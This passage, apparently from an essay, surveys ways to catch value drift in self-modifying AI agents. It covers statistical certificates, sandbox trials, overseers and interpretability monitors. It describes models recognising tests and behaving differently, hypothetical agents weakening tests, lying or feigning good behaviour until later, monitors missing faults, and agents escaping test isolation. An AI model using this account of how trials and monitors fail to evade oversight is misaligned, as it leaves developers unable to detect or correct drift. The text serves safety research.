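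One of their tests works like a series of bets. The current version and the changed version attempt the same fresh examples, and an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 repeatedly stakes a fixed fraction λ of their money on the changed version doing better. After *n* examples the gambler has

*E* = (1 + λ*X*₁)(1 + λ*X*₂) … (1 + λ*X*ₙ),

where *X* is 1 if only the changed version succeeds, −1 if only the current one does, and 0 for a tie. If λ is one half, a win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. When the update is no improvement, the bets are fair at best, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The developers can therefore look after every example and adopt the update if the total reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of adopting one that doesn't help.

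That covers a single update. To cover an unlimited number, Wu and colleagues divide the 5% between them, giving the *k*th attempt

5% × 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

The first attempt gets 2.5%, the second about 0.83%, and the tenth about 0.045%. Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), most terms cancel when the shares are added up, and the total never exceeds 5%. But the standard rises with each attempt. The gambler needs £40 on the first, which takes at least 10 wins, and £2,200 on the tenth, which takes at least 19.

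If the tests are valid, the system has at most a 5% chance of ever adopting an update that fails to improve its score. If it never adopts one, the score never falls from one version to the next, so there are no losses to accumulate.

This protection can require many more comparisons. In one numerical experiment, a quick check on eight examples let through at least one useless or harmful update in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The certificates let through none, but used about nine times as many comparisons. In an easier setting, the quick check made no mistakes either, so the certificates only added comparisons. Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier and tested two updates on 25,000 images each. They accepted one that raised accuracy by about 12 points. They rejected the other because it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, although it had looked 0.4 points better during development.

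None of these experiments involved values, and the method would have to change before it could protect them. An agent that already scores 98% has little room to improve, so developers would want to certify that each update lowers its score by no more than, say, 1 point. They would have to compare each new version with the original, because if they compared it only with the version it replaced, the score could fall by 60 points over 60 updates even if every certificate were valid.

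*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends this method to agents that help produce the data used to judge them. An update can change which situations the agent gets into, so the proposed test adjusts for that shift before accepting the update. Sengupta says the guarantee has not been proven to hold when the agent also proposes its own changes, and left the test out of the live coding runs because it took too long. A similar problem affects medical software. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for limiting errors over many updates assume that the data always come from the same distribution.

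An agent under such a test might also stop improving because it lacks the resources to gather enough evidence for its next update. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far an agent can reliably improve itself by changing its prompts, code and tools.

Wu and colleagues say their method can't fix a badly chosen objective, contaminated test data, or an evaluator that has changed. It also doesn't limit rare catastrophes. An update could make CodeBot honest in slightly more of the scenarios but also lead it to lie about the bug that matters most. The certificate would still be correct, because CodeBot's average would have risen.

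### Changes that might be improvements

Even a perfect measurement of an agent's values wouldn't show whether a change in them was bad. If a score counts how often the agent does what its original version would have done, improvements lower it just as much as harmful changes do.

One change of this sort is value systematisation, Richard Ngo's term for an agent coming to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his example of utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. The simpler theory gives answers where the intuitions were vague. It can also lead people to care about animals, which many would welcome, or to the extreme view that killing everyone would be good because it would end all suffering.

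An agent might begin to drift because its goals conflict. If being helpful sometimes requires being less than honest, the agent has to decide which matters more. An agent that keeps learning can save that decision, and any copies that share its memory could adopt it too.

An agent's concepts can also shift, and this can change what it thinks it has reason to care about. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to think that personal identity is just psychological continuity, and inferred that there is no sharp boundary between his future self and other people. He argued that it therefore makes no sense to care greatly about your own future and not at all about theirs.

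Three cases help to separate drift from legitimate change.

In the first, a man grows up in a slaveholding family and thinks slavery is natural. As an adult he talks to people who have escaped it, checks what they tell him, and comes to believe slavery is monstrous.

Imagine an assistant that values honesty, its users' freedom to choose, and their wellbeing. It decides that honesty and freedom mattered only because they are good for people, and starts pursuing wellbeing alone. Most of its conversations don't change, so it would probably do well on tests its developers wrote before the change. But it lies to a patient who asks about a frightening diagnosis.

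Finally, suppose an agent wants conscious beings to have good lives, then studies the brain and concludes that nothing there matches its idea of consciousness. It could go on valuing the everyday idea, as some people with this view do, move its concern to something that exists according to its new theory, or decide that nothing matters. Turner's puzzle about what being "near" a diamond means for a program is a milder version of this problem.

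Developers could judge these changes by whether the earlier self would endorse them, by what the developers intended, or by the quality of the process that led to them. In the slavery case, the man's parents and teachers can stand in for the developers.

| Change | Earlier self's endorsement | Developers' intent | Quality of the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man rejects slavery | Drift | Drift | Legitimate |
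| The assistant keeps only wellbeing | Drift by its old standard of honesty, though its old concern for wellbeing might approve | Drift, if they wanted honesty for its own sake | Possibly legitimate, if the reasoning was careful |
| The agent's idea of consciousness dissolves | Unclear, because the earlier self thinks in terms of the old idea | Unclear, because the developers probably do too | The new belief may be sound, but it doesn't determine what to value next |

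#### The earlier self's endorsement

This is the easiest of the three standards to apply, because developers can run the old checkpoint, describe the new version's choices to it, and have it evaluate them. Turner's agent uses this standard whenever it compares an update with its current values.

Counting a change as drift whenever the earlier self would reject it makes that self's mistakes permanent. The young slaveholder would have condemned what he later became, and the agent that values fake diamonds would reject real ones. In Goertzel's more ordinary example, he expected at 18 never to have children because they would distract him from research, and he now has five. His 18-year-old self might have objected, but that doesn't seem like enough reason to call the change drift.

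One way to judge a change in values is to ask the earlier self which ways of changing it would accept, rather than whether it likes the result. A slaveholder, for example, might have agreed that he wanted to know the truth about how slaves lived. But if he accepts learning the truth as a way to change and hates the values it leads to, his endorsement gives conflicting answers.

#### The developers' intent

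Developers who judge changes against the values they intended can correct an agent that started with the wrong ones. But the developers' own values can be wrong, as were those of parents who raised a child to keep slaves, and a company might call a change drift because it costs money. This is a serious objection, but developers can change their minds later, and an agent that accepts correction can then follow them.

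A bigger problem seems to be that the developers' intent often doesn't cover the question at hand. Nobody at a software company is likely to have decided what their assistant should value if consciousness turns out to be a confused idea. As *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, when human preferences are poorly defined, an agent has to reason about which goals people would endorse. If the agent fills in the gaps, its own judgement becomes part of the standard meant to check it. The developers can ask it to stop and consult them, but they may not know the answer either.

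#### The quality of the process

A good process might require accurate information, freedom from manipulation, and enough time to consider objections. This is the only one of the three standards by which the man's rejection of slavery is clearly acceptable. Anthropic appeals to a similar standard in its constitution for Claude, which sets out the values and character it wants the model to have. Anthropic hopes that Claude will reflect on its values and come to endorse them, and asks to hear about any remaining disagreement.

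Careful reflection can still lead to terrible conclusions. Someone could reason patiently and consistently from a dislike of suffering to the view that everyone should die. If developers reject that view because it's appalling, they are judging the result, not the reasoning. If they add a rule that good reasoning never leads to mass murder, they have built one of their own values into the definition of good reasoning. And if Soares is right about reflection, two equally careful agents could end up with different values.

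Goertzel adds that an agent should welcome a radical change in itself only if there is real continuity between its old and new goals and evidence that its core commitments will survive. Continuity alone can't be enough, because the agent that fell from 98% to 68% in half-point steps changed smoothly. The second condition requires someone to decide which commitments are core.

The developers' intent is probably the best standard available for a tripwire on an agent like CodeBot. Comparing the agent with earlier versions helps detect a change, and evidence that a good process produced the change is a reason to reconsider an alarm. Developers who can't decide whether a change is legitimate should usually hold it back, because they can adopt it later, while an agent with bad new values might resist losing them. But waiting can also do harm, as it did when people remained enslaved while others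 made up their minds about slavery.

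## Sandbox trials watched by overseers

Developers can hold back a doubtful change only if they notice it before it reaches users, and a sandbox trial is meant to give them that chance.

### The same situations for both versions

Suppose CodeBot's developers apply a week of learning to a copy and run the old and new versions through the same simulated projects, each with the same files, failing test and impatient user. Overseers read what each version did and mark any misconduct, ideally without knowing which version they are reading. The developers then look at the situations where only one version misbehaved.

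Running the old version as well doubles the computation, but without it nobody could tell a bad update from a hard situation. If both versions delete a test that plainly contradicts the project's specification, the update didn't cause the deletion. Each version also needs several attempts at every situation, because language models' outputs are partly random. If the old version weakens a test in 5 attempts out of 20 and the new one does so in 6, the two are probably much the same, but a single attempt from each could have made either look worse.

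The sandbox copy needs the agent's memory, instructions and tools as well as its weights. It also needs to write to a separate memory, because any notes that reached the working agent would update it.

### Worlds that don't look like tests

Jake Cannell, who writes about brain-inspired AI, proposed a far more elaborate sandbox in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). His "simboxes" are worlds in which artificial agents grow up, cooperate, compete and die without learning that they are simulated. The simplest could be a text adventure narrated by a language model. Later ones would resemble Minecraft, and the most complex would be closer to *The Matrix*, though usually with a fantasy setting.

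Cannell chooses a fantasy setting so that the agents never come across computers. They would have no word for "simulation" and no modern science to help them guess that they are in one. Magic replaces technology, giving clever agents hard problems to solve and letting designers include spells as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Panels of people watch the agents and score how well each one serves the wishes of others, and simpler AI systems learn to predict those scores so that the judging can keep up with the agents. The judges can also search an agent's memories and past thoughts. The agents never see the verdicts, so they can't learn to please the judges.

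The final test comes when one agent has won enough magical power to rule its world. It must choose between giving up its own life to revive and permanently empower all the other agents, and keeping its power forever at their expense. Cannell also suggests judging the winning agents by copying the other agents out of several finished worlds and asking which world they would like to live in.

An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to behave well, so the judges would learn little about its values from its good behaviour. Cannell thinks this is a bigger problem than agents discovering that they are in a simulation and hacking their way out. He wants designers to write religions that don't judge kindness, or that judge people by arbitrary rules.

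He argues that the scheme could be cheap. If a company needs *N* training runs to arrive at a good design, it can do all *N* in simboxes and then add one run in the real world. The simulated scenery costs little compared with the agents. One reviewer was less sure, arguing that a small village might be enough to expose a psychopath, but that testing how agents treat outsiders would require a much bigger society.

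Under this plan, the deployed agent comes from a new training run, so the judges have tested its design but have never seen the agent itself. Turner's overseers, by contrast, watch a copy of the agent they may adopt. A simbox could still show whether agents of a certain design tend to stay kind as they learn. Cannell expects the agents' scores to fluctuate, especially early in life, and asks for many tests partly for that reason.

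In an online exchange while Cannell was still writing the essay, a critic strongly supported sandbox tests but doubted that they were enough, because the same starting code might produce a well-behaved AI in the sandbox and a dangerous one when developers ran it with access to the real world. Cannell agreed that no test can make a bad design good, but he thought good behaviour would carry over if the simulated worlds were varied enough. He argued that a simulation of a nuclear weapon has to get the physics exactly right, while intelligence and kindness work in much the same way under very different physics. An agent that had learned to help every sort of being it met should help people too.

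The critic gave the example of a simple animatronic robot, which looks as if it has wishes but doesn't. An AI that devoted itself to empowering such robots would be doing the wrong thing, yet it might have passed every test in a world where anything that looked alive really was alive. Cannell's reply reasonably describes what the tests would need to cover, but it gives the testers no way to know when they have covered enough.

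Today's language models are also hard to keep as ignorant as Cannell's agents, because they learn from text that discusses simulations, AI and AI testing at length. Cannell advises against using a simbox for a fully aware AI that has read much of the internet, partly because its awareness could spoil the test.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

Suppose the changed CodeBot goes through 1,000 independent runs without misbehaving once. If it misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

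*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

The developers can therefore be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%, which still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so they would need about three million clean runs to lower it to one failure in a million.

The runs also have to be independent. The developers could get 1,000 runs by writing only 20 situations and rewording each one 50 times. But if CodeBot always handles a situation the same way however it is worded, those runs count as only 20, and the limit is about 14%.

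A sandbox trial can miss a large increase in rare misconduct. Suppose an update raises the chance that CodeBot deletes a user's files from 1 in 10,000 uses to 1 in 1,000. Over a million uses, the expected number of deletions rises from 100 to 1,000. Yet a trial of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of including no deletions.

Testers can learn more from the same number of runs if they know which situations are risky. If CodeBot has a reason to delete files in only 1 use out of 100, and never deletes them otherwise, testers can fill the trial with those cases. A thousand clean runs would then suggest at most about 30 deletions in a million uses.

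These calculations assume that the agent meets the same kinds of situation in the trial as in use, and behaves the same way in both. If 1% of real uses are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the agent misbehaves in half of them, it will fail 5,000 times in a million uses even after a perfect trial.

### When the agent recognises the trial

An agent may behave differently in a trial because it realises that it's in one. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and the rates they measure depend heavily on how they test for it.

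| Model | Sign of awareness | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Responses that showed awareness in automated tests | About 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Unprompted mention of a test | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Correct identification when asked afterwards | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unprompted mention of a test | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Correct identification when asked afterwards | 45.5% |
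| Claude Mythos Preview | Signs inside the network | About 29% |

The figure for Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, comes from Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, produced the figures for the two Opus models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses them to show why counting a model's remarks isn't enough. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests far less often than Opus 4.5, but was much better at identifying them when asked. A developer who saw only the drop in remarks might conclude that the problem was going away.

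The result for Mythos Preview comes from a method that checks the network's internal activity for awareness of being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the method detected clear signs of this awareness in 6.8% of the model's turns, while the model mentioned a test in only 1.1%. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of either kind, the model did not mention a test.

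Silent awareness is hard to confirm because researchers usually can't know what a model recognised at a given moment. Donnelly and colleagues tried to get around this by training a model with 27 billion weights to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to one set of exam questions, but also to 14.8% of its answers in ordinary conversations. Methods that read the network's internals could not reliably predict which answers would carry the sign.

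The sign is an imperfect measure. On a set of simulated workplace dilemmas, the model added it in only 0.2% of cases, while the model it was made from had mentioned being in an evaluation in 13.5%. Training may have taught the model to link the sign mainly with exam questions.

Newer models can also recognise tests. In June 2026 Anthropic described this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and not always spoken, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion weights, using simple detectors that read each model's internal activity. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the best detector for each model would pick the test more than 70% of the time. In the Olmo family, the signal was present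 before the models had any training as assistants and grew during the first stage of that training. A self-modifying agent could therefore start out with some ability to recognise trials, even if none of its own updates taught it to.

So far, awareness of being tested seems to have a small effect on behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of this awareness. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but most other results barely changed. Even this may exaggerate the problem, because the model may consider whether it is being tested as part of spotting people with bad intentions, which it would also do in real use. Anthropic also reported only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. Donnelly and colleagues cite mixed results from other models, including a study in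 which adding or removing thoughts about a test had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

But an update can change how often an agent recognises a trial, and this could hide drift even if both versions go through exactly the same situations. Suppose an old and a new version recognise tests as often as Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did when asked, and behave perfectly whenever they do. The rest of the time, the old version misbehaves in 5% of cases and the new one in 8%. In the trial, the developers see

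0.875 × 5% ≈ 4.4% for the old version, and

0.545 × 8% ≈ 4.4% for the new one.

The update has made the agent 60% more likely to misbehave in real use, but the trial shows no difference. This is close to a worst case, because real models don't always behave perfectly when they suspect a test. Still, developers should measure test awareness in both versions and be suspicious of an update that raises it.

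Testers can also make the trial harder to recognise by replaying real work. CodeBot's copy could receive yesterday's user requests, along with the files those users had open. Once the copy does something the original didn't, though, the recording no longer helps, and the testers have to invent the user's reply.

An agent could also suspect at all times that it is in a trial. One commenter on Cannell's essay imagined an advanced AI that would act nicely for a very long time in case it was in a simulation, then turn bad. Cannell answered that his agents wouldn't have the concepts to think of this. Developers of language models can't give that answer, and no trial of reasonable length would expose such an agent.

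### Months of memory

Developers can now use automated tools to test a model in thousands of short scenarios. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that this will become much harder once agents carry months of memories. Testers could write an artificial memory as large as a real one, but they would struggle to recreate how one event leads to another. For example, CodeBot might save a note in March that a certain user hates delays. In April the note leads it to skip a check, the user is delighted, and CodeBot records that too. By June it habitually skips checks because of a history that nobody would have thought to write.

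Copying the working agent's real memory solves part of the problem, but it also brings private information into the trial. If every user's CodeBot has its own memory, each one needs its own trial. With 10,000 users and 1,000 runs for each, weekly trials would take 10 million runs a week. A real memory may also make the trial easier for the agent to recognise. If a CodeBot's memory contains only work on a payroll system, being given a video game to repair could well reveal that it is in a trial.

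Testing an agent with its current memory also can't show how next month's memory will change its behavior. The refund agent in Shao and colleagues' simulation changed little during its first 50 rounds, so a 50-round trial would have passed it shortly before its safety collapsed. Testers can simulate several months of use in a few days by letting the copy keep learning from simulated users, but it will learn whatever those users reward. If they are more patient or more honest than real users, the copy may pick up better habits than the working agent will.

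Another option is to test the working agent at regular intervals, which takes a lot of resources. Companies may instead test agents without realistic memory and hope the results carry over. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that such tests will be good enough if agents store what they learn as text and can't move too far from the version developers tested. An agent that keeps changing its own weights might satisfy neither condition.

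### Options the sandbox leaves out

An agent can't misuse a power that the sandbox doesn't give it. If the simulated office has no email, a thousand clean runs don't show whether CodeBot would send a customer's records to a stranger. A drifted agent might behave well in the trial only because bad behaviour would have gained it nothing.

Testers can add imitations to the sandbox, such as a fake bank account or an administrator's password that opens nothing important. The more tempting these are, the more they may look like bait. Companies rarely keep their most powerful password in a file called "passwords", so an agent trained on text about computer security may identify such a file as a test.

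The largest powers are also the hardest to imitate. A company can fake a bank account, but it would have to fake far more to show how an agent would behave if it controlled the company. In Cannell's design, the winning agent does get to rule a world, which is one of the design's best features, but this is possible only because that world is imaginary from the start. One reviewer also worried that an agent might be less ambitious in a world with few resources than it would be in ours.

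Testers could make a trial more realistic by connecting it to real services, but a badly behaved copy could then do damage outside the sandbox. In 2026, agents at more than one AI company reached real computer systems from test environments that should have isolated them.

### Who should watch

The trial records what each version did, and someone has to judge those records. Turner gives the job to copies of the present version. Developers could also use an earlier checkpoint, a different model, or people.

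| Overseer | Does it hold the values to protect? | Does it share the new version's blind spots? | Does it understand the new version? | Can developers afford it for every update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the present version | Yes, unless it has already drifted | Mostly | Very well | Usually |
| An earlier checkpoint | Yes, if that checkpoint had them | Many of them | Well at first, then less | Usually |
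| A different model | Only so far as its own developers wanted the same things | Fewer | Less well | Usually |
| People | They come closest to the developers' intent, but may disagree | Fewest, though they have their own | Slowly, and perhaps not at all if it is much cleverer | Only for a small sample |

Copies of CodeBot's current version are convenient overseers, but if last month's update made CodeBot favor clean results too strongly, all the copies will share that bias and may approve an update that strengthens it.

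Adding more copies of the same overseer doesn't help much. If four overseers each miss a certain fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. But four copies with the same blind spot will usually miss it together, so all four could still miss it close to 20% of the time. Adding a different model should help more, though its mistakes won't be fully independent either, because many language models learn from much the same public text.

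People are the best judges of whether an agent did what its developers wanted, because the developers can ask them to apply the developers' own standard. But if each run takes ten minutes to read, one person would need 167 hours to read 1,000 runs. To finish within its five-hour cycle, Cursor would need 34 people reading without a break.

A sensible arrangement is to have models read every run and people read only those the models disagree about. If the models disagree on 2% of 1,000 runs, one person could read those 20 in three hours and twenty minutes, at ten minutes each. This saves a lot of work, but no person would see a fault that all the models miss, so the developers should also have people read some runs chosen at random.

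### An earlier version as judge

*Consent-Based RL* (2026) proposes a way to use an earlier checkpoint in reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. In its example, a delivery robot is being trained to be fast. While trying things out, the robot cuts across a kerb, runs over some pedestrians and arrives early, and training then makes it more likely to do this again. Under the proposal, a model would review the record of the drive before any training on it, and could refuse to let the robot learn from it.

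The robot might come to tolerate such drives after millions of episodes, so in the post, a frozen copy of the original model makes the decision. Developers can also consult checkpoints from later in training. If the original approves an episode and a later checkpoint rejects it, a person reads the record, and the developers investigate what happened in training between the two.

An old judge may lack concepts that the agent has since learned. In the post's example, the robot appears to hit a box, and only the newer model can recognize that there's a person inside. The old judge would approve the episode, and the robot would learn that it's fine to hit people in boxes. A later checkpoint could reject the episode, but only if the developers happened to save one after the robot learned to recognize people in boxes and before it stopped avoiding harm to them.

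The post predicts that a model with good values would treat the habit as a compulsion, like a smoker who still says that smoking is bad, so the trained model would reveal its disagreement when asked. This may be true, but a model could equally come to approve of what it does. More practically, the post also suggests training the original model to predict what happens in the robot's environment. It could then learn what the boxes contain without being rewarded for hitting them.

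An agent still needs a trial after it learns from an experience, even if a judge approved that experience beforehand. Zhao and colleagues' household agents became less safe after reading notes about harmless chores, and a judge would presumably have approved all of those notes. The post suggests asking the judge which personality traits an episode would strengthen, then training on the episode to check the answer. This experiment would show how far developers can rely on approval alone.

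Readers of the post pointed out that an agent that learns only from approved episodes has a reason to make its work look good to the judge. A delivery robot has few ways to persuade the judge, but a language model could write whatever the judge finds convincing. Cannell avoids this by withholding verdicts from his agents, and developers running a sandbox trial can do the same by never training on its results.

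Developers may select for deception without meaning to. Suppose an overseer wrongly passes 5% of bad updates. If the developers try 20 bad versions of an update, and the overseer's mistakes are independent, there's a 64% chance that at least one gets through. They would then adopt that version because it fooled the overseer. To avoid this, they could limit the number of retries or bring in a new overseer for the final decision.

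According to the post, its method would probably cost far more than ordinary training but should pay off, because developers could reuse the approved episodes and because a model that doesn't cheat would be more help in building the next one.

### Automated auditors

An automated auditor is a model that does much of the testers' work by inventing situations, playing the user, and having a model score the results. Petri, a widely used tool of this kind, can cover thousands of scenarios in the time people would need for a few, so it suits agents that change often.

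Auditors can give misleading results without anyone intending it. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Data from the auditor Petri suggested the opposite, and Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. Anthropic had other measurements to compare with Petri's, but a team relying on one auditor wouldn't have known to question its results.

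Developers can measure how often an auditor misses faults only by testing it on faults they already know about. They could train a copy of CodeBot to weaken tests in secret, mix it in with ordinary copies, and count how often the auditor identifies it. They would need to repeat this with many kinds of fault, since an auditor that is good at finding lies may be poor at finding leaks. For example, Das and colleagues' monitor caught 71% of harmful outputs overall and wrongly flagged 9.7% of safe ones, but it did much worse on failures that came from changed tools.

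An auditor with those error rates would judge single outputs poorly, but it could still help compare two versions. Suppose it reads 1,000 outputs from each. If the old version's outputs are all safe, it will wrongly flag about 97 of them. If 10% of the new version's outputs are harmful, it will flag about 158, and the developers will have good reason to investigate. The comparison works only if the auditor makes the same kinds of mistake with both versions, and a new version that had become more persuasive might get more harmful outputs past it.

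The comparison also fails when harm is rare. If only one of the new version's 1,000 outputs were harmful, the auditor would flag about 98, which is too close to the old version's 97 for anyone to tell the two apart.

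## Interpretability checks on an update

An auditor reading outputs can easily overlook one harmful answer in a thousand, but developers can also examine how the update behind that answer changed the network. A behavioural test shows what the agent does in the sampled situations. Developers use interpretability checks to try to find out whether the mechanism behind a behaviour is still in place, which could tell them something about situations that nobody tried.

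The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking that a car's brakes still connect to its wheels while the engine changes. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for something, such as a request for harm. Suppose researchers had identified 50 features inside CodeBot that together make it refuse to write malware. They could monitor those 50 instead of testing every possible request. The check might take little enough computation to run on every batch of updates, and it could warn the developers early, since a mechanism could decay while CodeBot still passed most of its tests.

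The Initiative admits that these tools don't exist yet. In January 2026 it wrote that researchers can describe a fixed network's features but have no mature methods for following them as the network learns. Experiments have tested parts of the idea, mostly on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

### Projecting activations onto a direction

When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, which, unlike the weights, change from one text to the next. Many traits correspond roughly to directions in these activations. For example, shifting the activations one way makes a model flatter users more, and shifting them the opposite way makes it do so less. A direction for a character trait is called a persona vector.

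To find one, researchers give a model some instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. They average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. Suppose a layer has only two activations, where a real one has thousands. They average (4, 5) when the instructions tell the model to be harmless, and (1, 1) when the instructions tell it to ignore safety. The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction

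*d* = (0.6, 0.8).

Developers can now score any version of the model by projecting its activations onto *d*, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. If the activations on some neutral questions average (3, 4) before an update and (2, 3) after it, the scores are

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.0 before, and

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 after.

The fall of 1.4 suggests that the model has become less harmless. But the score changes only when the activations move along *d*. An update that moved them to (7, 1) would move them at right angles to *d*, so the score would stay at exactly 5.0 even though they had moved more than three times as far.

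Researchers can test whether a direction in a model's activations affects its behaviour by adding that direction while the model writes, a method called steering. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that two groups made models misaligned by adding a persona direction and suppressed the misalignment by subtracting it. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behaviour change as a result.

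Developers can also use persona vectors to screen training data before an update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes projecting each training example onto a persona direction to flag those likely to shift the model's character, including some that ordinary content filters miss. CodeBot's developers could check a week of feedback this way before training on it.

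### Following seven traits through training

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested an interpretability check on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They built a direction for each of seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They then trained the models on narrow datasets, such as bad medical advice, insecure code and harmless maths problems. Every ten training steps, they used 115 neutral questions to measure how far the models had moved along each direction.

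Nghiem and colleagues counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. For each model, they used four datasets to train a statistical program to identify which shifts were associated with dangerous checkpoints, then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets. They also tested programs that used other measurements.

| What the program used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
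|---|---|---|
| Shifts along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along a single "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss (the error that training tries to reduce) | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The last row supports the earlier point that how far the weights move is a poor guide to changes in values. At Cursor's pace of one release every five hours, the false-alarm rate in the first row would mean a false alarm about every ten days, while the single persona vector would cause more than one a day. All five false alarms from the seven directions came in training runs that later became dangerous, so they may have been early warnings.

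Nghiem and colleagues also checked whether the program was only detecting large changes from training. They trained each model on reckless advice about extreme sports, and separately on sensible answers to the same questions. In two of the models, the sensible answers moved the model about two-thirds as far along the seven directions as the reckless ones did, or slightly more. The program still missed only 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

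These results are impressive, but they give little reason to expect an early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, the alarm sounded before the models' answers crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The method is useful mainly because it takes fewer resources than repeatedly testing behaviour.

A program trained to detect dangerous checkpoints needs examples of the danger to learn from. Nghiem and colleagues' program missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when they removed the harmful-advice datasets from its training, and 68% when they removed the one other dataset that had made all four models misbehave. A program trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, though retraining it on examples from that model cut this to 16.4%.

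The method didn't work reliably on models that were already misaligned at the start, even after recalibration, which is its most serious limitation for a self-modifying agent. If CodeBot has already drifted when its developers install the monitor, the monitor may not be usable. Nghiem and colleagues tested only training on example answers, and leave open whether the same patterns appear when a model learns from reward.

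### Comparing the network before and after

Model diffing compares a network's internals before and after training. It is meant to find changes that nobody was looking for, whereas a persona vector measures a trait chosen in advance.

One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few for each piece of text. People or other models then describe each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a "toxic persona" feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially raising this feature pushed the original model towards misalignment more than raising any other feature did.

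A crosscoder builds one dictionary for two networks. Each feature has a single strength *f* for a given text, but its own direction in each network:

old activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

new activations ≈ *f*₁*d*₁′ + *f*₂*d*₂′ + …

Training seems to have introduced a feature if its direction is long in the new network and has almost no length in the old one, but this test can mislead. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a Gemma model with 2 billion weights before and after it was trained as a chat assistant. The usual way of training a crosscoder marked 3,176 features as new, but most of them were also present in the old network. A different way of training the crosscoder largely fixed this, and found understandable new features for refusing harmful requests and for noticing when a user has said something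 false.

Even the better crosscoder can't tell a new feature from an old one that now responds to different situations. This is a serious gap in checking for value drift, because CodeBot has always had some concept of deleting a test, and the change that matters is in when that concept becomes active.

Crosscoders also work poorly when training changes only a few behaviours. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that prioritises whatever differs between the two networks. The paper reports that, on ten altered models with 1 to 9 billion weights, this version reliably found the directions responsible for the new behaviour. It did about as well as methods that don't use a dictionary.

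One of those simpler methods is to subtract the old activations from the new ones. In a second paper led by Minder, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers did this for the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the results. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the new model's activations as the model wrote. One model had trained only on sequences of numbers that gave it a hidden preference for cats. Its average difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and with the difference added, the model put cats in a joke it was asked to write about a barista and a physicist.

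The researchers gave these results to an investigator running on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 altered models had been trained on. It could also send five prompts to the old and new models. It identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only talk to the models, even with 50 prompts. It got most of the details right in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the other investigator.

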